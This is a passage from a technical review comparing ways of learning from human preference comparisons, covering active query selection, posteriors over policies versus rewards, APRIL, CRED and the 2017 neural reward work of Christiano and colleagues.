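Active selection helped in one case, when a small model called Gemma-2B was trained on the harmlessness task. With random selection, training collapsed in some runs, which reduced the model's average score on general benchmarks by about 10 percentage points under one judge and 12 under another. The score barely changed with active selection.

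The evidence against EBC is indirect, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which favours pairs that the model already rates far apart. EBC instead favours pairs on which the sampled policies predict different answers. Other AI models supplied the preferences, so the study also can't show whether active selection makes questions easier for people.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found larger benefits in a simulated human–robot system. To predict preferences with 10% error, the learner needed 958 random queries, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule called boundary lookahead. At two minutes per query, boundary lookahead would save about 18 hours of experiments with a person compared with random querying. These totals depended heavily on how the researchers graded the learner. When they left out test pairs with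 nearly equal rewards, boundary lookahead reached the same error after about 50 queries.

Noisier answers increased the number of queries needed but also increased the relative advantage of active selection. As the number of dimensions grew, the advantage of information gain shrank, and it eventually needed more queries than random selection. A rule that works well on a policy with 12 or 16 parameters may therefore lose its advantage on a much larger one. EBC also lost its lead over QBD on the bicycle task, which had the largest of the 2012 policies, although Wilson and colleagues attribute the similar results there to the clips and start states.

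Most studies with people have not compared random queries with adaptive ones. Merker and colleagues included random queries in their simulations, but they adapted the queries to earlier answers in every condition of their study with 12 people.

The 25-person study by Tung and colleagues gives some evidence about where clips should come from. One of the methods compared with CRED based its clips on only the average of the distribution over rewards, with some random variation in the behaviour. That method's median correlation between the learned and true reward was 0.51 on the table task and 0.38 on the delivery task, both significantly lower than CRED's 0.97 and 0.78.

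This supports showing people the consequences of rival hypotheses, as posterior sampling does. But CRED also redesigned the environment for each query, so the human study again combines two effects, both of which contributed in simulation. No condition in the human study showed participants pairs chosen purely at random.

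## A distribution over policies or over rewards

A learner can also use answers about pairs of clips to update a distribution over reward functions. It looks for reward functions that score the preferred clips higher than the rejected ones, then finds a policy that maximizes the inferred reward.

A single model can combine the two approaches. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) derives a Bayesian posterior over both an agent's preferences and its policy. The paper addresses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons. A distribution over rewards implies a distribution over policies, because we can work out the best policy for each reward. Inferring rewards from policies is harder, because many rewards can lead to the same policy.

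### Two posteriors from the same answers

Let ξ⁺ be the clip that the person chose and ξ⁻ the one she rejected. The 2012 posterior over policy parameters is then

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ Φ( [d(ξ⁻, θ) − d(ξ⁺, θ)] / σr )

For a reward that is linear in features of the clip, the usual posterior over the reward weights w is

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) × ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−w·[φ(ξ⁺) − φ(ξ⁻)]))

Here φ(ξ) is a short list of measurements of the whole clip, such as a car's speed and its distance from other traffic, and w contains the weight the person gives to each. Biyik and colleagues use this form. Their prior limits w to a length of at most 1, because doubling every weight would not change the true ranking of the clips.

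The two S-shaped curves are almost the same, so the formulas differ mainly in how they score a clip. The first gives a high score to a clip that is close to what the policy with parameters θ would do, and the second to a clip with high total reward under w. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the 2012 method as fitting a reward function too, one that measures distance from an unknown target policy. A learner that knows the parameters of this reward already has a policy to run, whereas a learner with an ordinary reward can rank clips but still needs a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm to find good actions.

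Updating the reward posterior takes very little computation. The learner measures each clip's features once. Checking a candidate w against 50 answers about four features then takes 200 multiplications, whereas checking a candidate policy means simulating new clips from the start state of every past comparison. The reward learner needs more computation later, when it has to produce behaviour. Tung and colleagues, for example, must train a policy or run a trajectory optimiser for each set of weights they want to turn into a clip, and repeat this in each environment they consider.

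Having only a few weights also helps because the answers contain little information. Fifty answers supply at most 50 bits, which is half a bit for each of the bicycle policy's 100 parameters, or 12.5 bits for each of four weights. But the weights cannot express a preference about anything the features leave out. If no feature measures jerkiness, the answers of a person who dislikes jerky steering will look inconsistent.

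Maximising an estimated reward adds a further risk, because the agent may find behaviour that the estimate overrates. The 2012 learner doesn't maximise an estimated reward, but its formula can still give credit to policies that resemble neither clip.

### A car with a stronger engine

Suppose a car has to climb out of a valley, but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, and the reward has two features.

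| Engine | What the car does | Seconds at the top | Seconds in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reverses, then climbs | 8 | 4 |
| Weak | Drives forward and stalls | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Reverses, then stops | 0 | 4 |
| Strong | Drives straight up | 14 | 0 |
| Strong | Reverses, then climbs | 10 | 4 |

A policy learner that asks about the weak car will conclude that the target policy reverses first. If the car then gets a stronger engine, the learned policy still reaches the top, but takes 10 seconds when driving straight up would take 6. The policy posterior contains no information about why the person wanted the car to reverse. Updating it with the new car's simulator and the old answers wouldn't help either, because the update would favour policies that make the new car move like the old one.

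A reward learner can do better if it has found the right reward. Suppose there are two hypotheses about the person: she gives either 0.5 points for each second at the top or 1 point for each second in reverse. When she prefers the weak car that reverses and climbs to the one that stalls, both hypotheses put the preferred clip ahead by 4 points and give her answer a probability of 0.98. Her answer therefore can't separate them, even though they lead to different choices for the strong car. Driving straight up beats reversing by 7 points to 5 under the first hypothesis, but loses by 4 points to 0 under the second.

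Another comparison helps distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose she also prefers the car that reverses and climbs to the one that reverses and stops. The first hypothesis gave this answer a probability of 0.98 and the second gave it 0.5, so the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 66%. Four such answers would raise it to 94%. A learned reward therefore carries over to new dynamics only if the comparisons have separated what the person wants from what usually accompanies it.

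The learner has to decide which steps of a clip led to the preference, which Wirth and colleagues call the temporal credit assignment problem. The 2012 distance avoids this by counting every step equally. Wirth and colleagues add that splitting a judgement into rewards for single steps is error-prone if the person considers something missing from the learner's description of the state. They also note that a reward doesn't depend on the dynamics and is often simpler to learn than an estimate of long-term value.

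A posterior over policies has an advantage over one over rewards when clips are short. In the 2012 mountain car task, for example, a reward for reaching the top can't distinguish between two clips that end before the car gets there, but an expert with a target policy in mind can still choose between them.

### Learning from behaviour in APRIL

In *APRIL*, also published in 2012, Akrour and colleagues argued that policy parameters are a poor basis for learning preferences. People judge what a robot does, and a tiny change to one parameter can completely change its behaviour, for instance by making it turn left instead of right at an obstacle. The objection applies only partly to the policy posterior method, which also judges a policy by its clips and never assumes that similar parameters deserve similar ratings. But abrupt changes in behaviour would make the posterior change abruptly too,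 and Hybrid Monte Carlo needs reliable gradients. The randomness of the softmax policy smooths some of these jumps.

In APRIL, a neural network controls the robot, while the learner describes each behaviour by a vector u, the share of time the robot spends in each situation. The learner finds these situations by grouping similar sensor and motor readings, so nobody has to design the features. The score of a behaviour is w·u, where w contains a weight for each situation.

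To choose which behaviour to show the expert next, the learner fits two sets of weights for each candidate. One is fitted to the old rankings plus the candidate ranked above the best behaviour so far, and the other to the old rankings plus the candidate ranked below it. The learner uses these two fits, instead of the full set of weights consistent with the expert's rankings, to estimate how good the winner of the comparison would be. IBPS, the 2013 successor, replaced the two fits with samples from a posterior over w.

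Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a mountain car with 37 policy parameters and on the cancer treatment model with 397. A program ranked the behaviours. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration, after 15 rankings on both tasks. Fifteen yes/no answers were enough to learn a useful score, though not to locate 397 parameters directly, and the computer could then use that score to search the parameters without further rankings.

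The 50 queries that EBC needed in its own mountain car task cannot be fairly compared with APRIL's results, because APRIL's expert ranked whole runs of up to 1,000 steps without mistakes, while EBC's expert gave noisy answers about 10-step clips.

### Reward weights in robotics

Later robotics research keeps the linear reward and samples its weights. Biyik and colleagues draw 1,000 weight vectors from the posterior with a Markov chain. An earlier method optimised the start state and both action sequences for every query, which took 36 seconds per query in a driving simulation and 146 seconds for a swimming robot. Choosing ten queries at a time from 500,000 prepared pairs reduced the time to about three seconds per query.

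The prepared clips came from random actions. Biyik and colleagues point out that comparisons of bad behaviour can still reveal the true reward, as long as the clips cover the range of the features. A policy learner has less freedom in choosing clips, because two clips that are both far from the target may provide little information about how the target behaves.

Ten people then answered 150 questions on each of two tasks. The researchers chose the questions using a volume-removal score. They judged that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. For a robot that tosses an object into one of two baskets, 100 answers were enough for reasonable results, and the learned weights reflected which basket each person favoured. The posterior was wider for two people with unusual driving preferences, one of whom preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

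CRED (Tung et al., 2026) uses queries with different arrangements of objects or terrain, and updates one distribution over w with all the answers. This depends on the same reward applying in every environment. A policy posterior could combine these answers only if a single policy covered every arrangement.

Reward weights are also interpretable, so Merker and colleagues can edit a prior based on demonstrations one feature at a time. As described earlier, they discard what the demonstrations suggested about poorly taught features. They also pull the weights towards zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant to the task.

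Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, this edited prior improved the reward of the selected trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. A version that only ruled out irrelevant features improved the reward less, so ruling them out accounted for only part of the gain. Such edits would be hard to make to the bicycle policy, because none of its 100 parameters stands for something like "dislikes leaning".

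### From a target policy to a neural reward

Christiano and colleagues kept the 2012 paper's query format, in which a person compares two short clips, but changed most of the rest.

| Part of the method | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the answers estimate | The parameters of a target policy | A neural network that gives a reward at each step |
| How the learner represents uncertainty | Samples from a posterior | An ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the answers |
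| How it obtains a policy | It picks the most probable sample | It trains an agent on the average of the three rewards |
| Where the clips start | In the same state | Generally in different states |
| Who answers | A program that follows the answer model | Mainly paid contractors |

With a neural reward, a designer no longer had to choose features or a distance between clips. The network assigns credit by finding rewards for single steps whose totals explain the preferences over many clips. Asking about single steps would have made this easier, but on the robotics tasks each answer about a single step was much less useful, and the same results would have required significantly more comparisons.

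On each of eight simulated robotics tasks, people answered 700 queries about clips of one to two seconds, and the learner performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. One of the researchers answered the queries for two tasks, and contractors answered them for the other six. Results varied more on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 human answers each. The learner improved substantially on most of the games but never beat the first level of Qbert.

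The researchers also taught behaviours for which they had no reward function, the situation that the 2012 bicycle task was meant to represent. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 answers, given in under an hour. The researchers gave these answers themselves, so the result doesn't show how well an untrained person would teach the robot.

Christiano and colleagues also used disagreement within the ensemble to choose queries. This rule did worse than random selection on some tasks, in a comparison that used 700 program-generated answers and five runs for each robotics task, and 5,500 answers and three runs for most of the Atari games. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the estimated value of the information each answer would provide.

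One possible reason is that three networks are a very small sample. Suppose each has a 5% chance of badly misjudging an unfamiliar pair. At least one network would then misjudge about 14% of the candidates, so a rule that keeps only the most disputed tenth, as theirs did, could select nothing but these pairs. The answers would correct individual networks but add little to what the other two had already learned. A larger sample from a posterior would be less sensitive to single errors.

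Better query selection could also save little money. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, halving the number of questions would save about $18, so a selection rule that did this would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that to compute. The savings would be larger if a surgeon or an engineer had to answer the questions.

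### Where later work has gone

Zhou and Biyik (2026) describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes the 2017 system, as the dominant way to align decision-making agents with what people intend. Ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, remain common ways to represent uncertainty about neural rewards. Full Bayesian methods have been hard to apply because neural networks have so many parameters.

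Zhou and Biyik's method restores a posterior with a manageable amount of computation. It trains a reward network on a small set of answers and records how the parameters move. It extracts 200 directions from these movements and keeps a Gaussian distribution over positions along them. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution without revisiting earlier answers. The learner can then draw as many reward networks from the distribution as it needs.

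In the experiments described earlier, the method predicted new answers at least as well overall as the four methods it was compared with, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Agents trained on its rewards did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the true reward. The agents' result is weak evidence because the tasks came from D4RL, where agents can score well even when trained on wrong rewards.

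The same reduction to a few directions could shrink the posterior over a large neural policy. But each update would still require simulated clips, the most computationally demanding part of the 2012 method.

Researchers have also continued to develop methods that learn policies directly, but most of these don't use a posterior. The 2025 methods of Khorasani et al. and Cho et al., like *SP3O* and *RoDiF* in 2026, each train a single policy from comparisons. Recent methods that use a distribution to choose queries usually define it over rewards. Examples include the methods of Merker et al., Tung et al. and Zhou et al., as well as PSPL (Agnihotri et al.).

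None of these studies compared a posterior over policies with a posterior over rewards using the same query answers. Comparisons of single policies with learned rewards have favored each in some cases, as DPPO's mixed results illustrate. The main reasons to prefer a posterior over rewards are therefore that it takes less computation to update, can be reused in new environments and works with standard reinforcement learning.

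A posterior over rewards doesn't solve the problem of disagreement between people. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of human annotators, none of the five methods predicted new answers well. They attribute this to differences in what the annotators wanted, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. The 2012 posterior can have several peaks, but its answer model also assumes that every answer refers to the same target policy.
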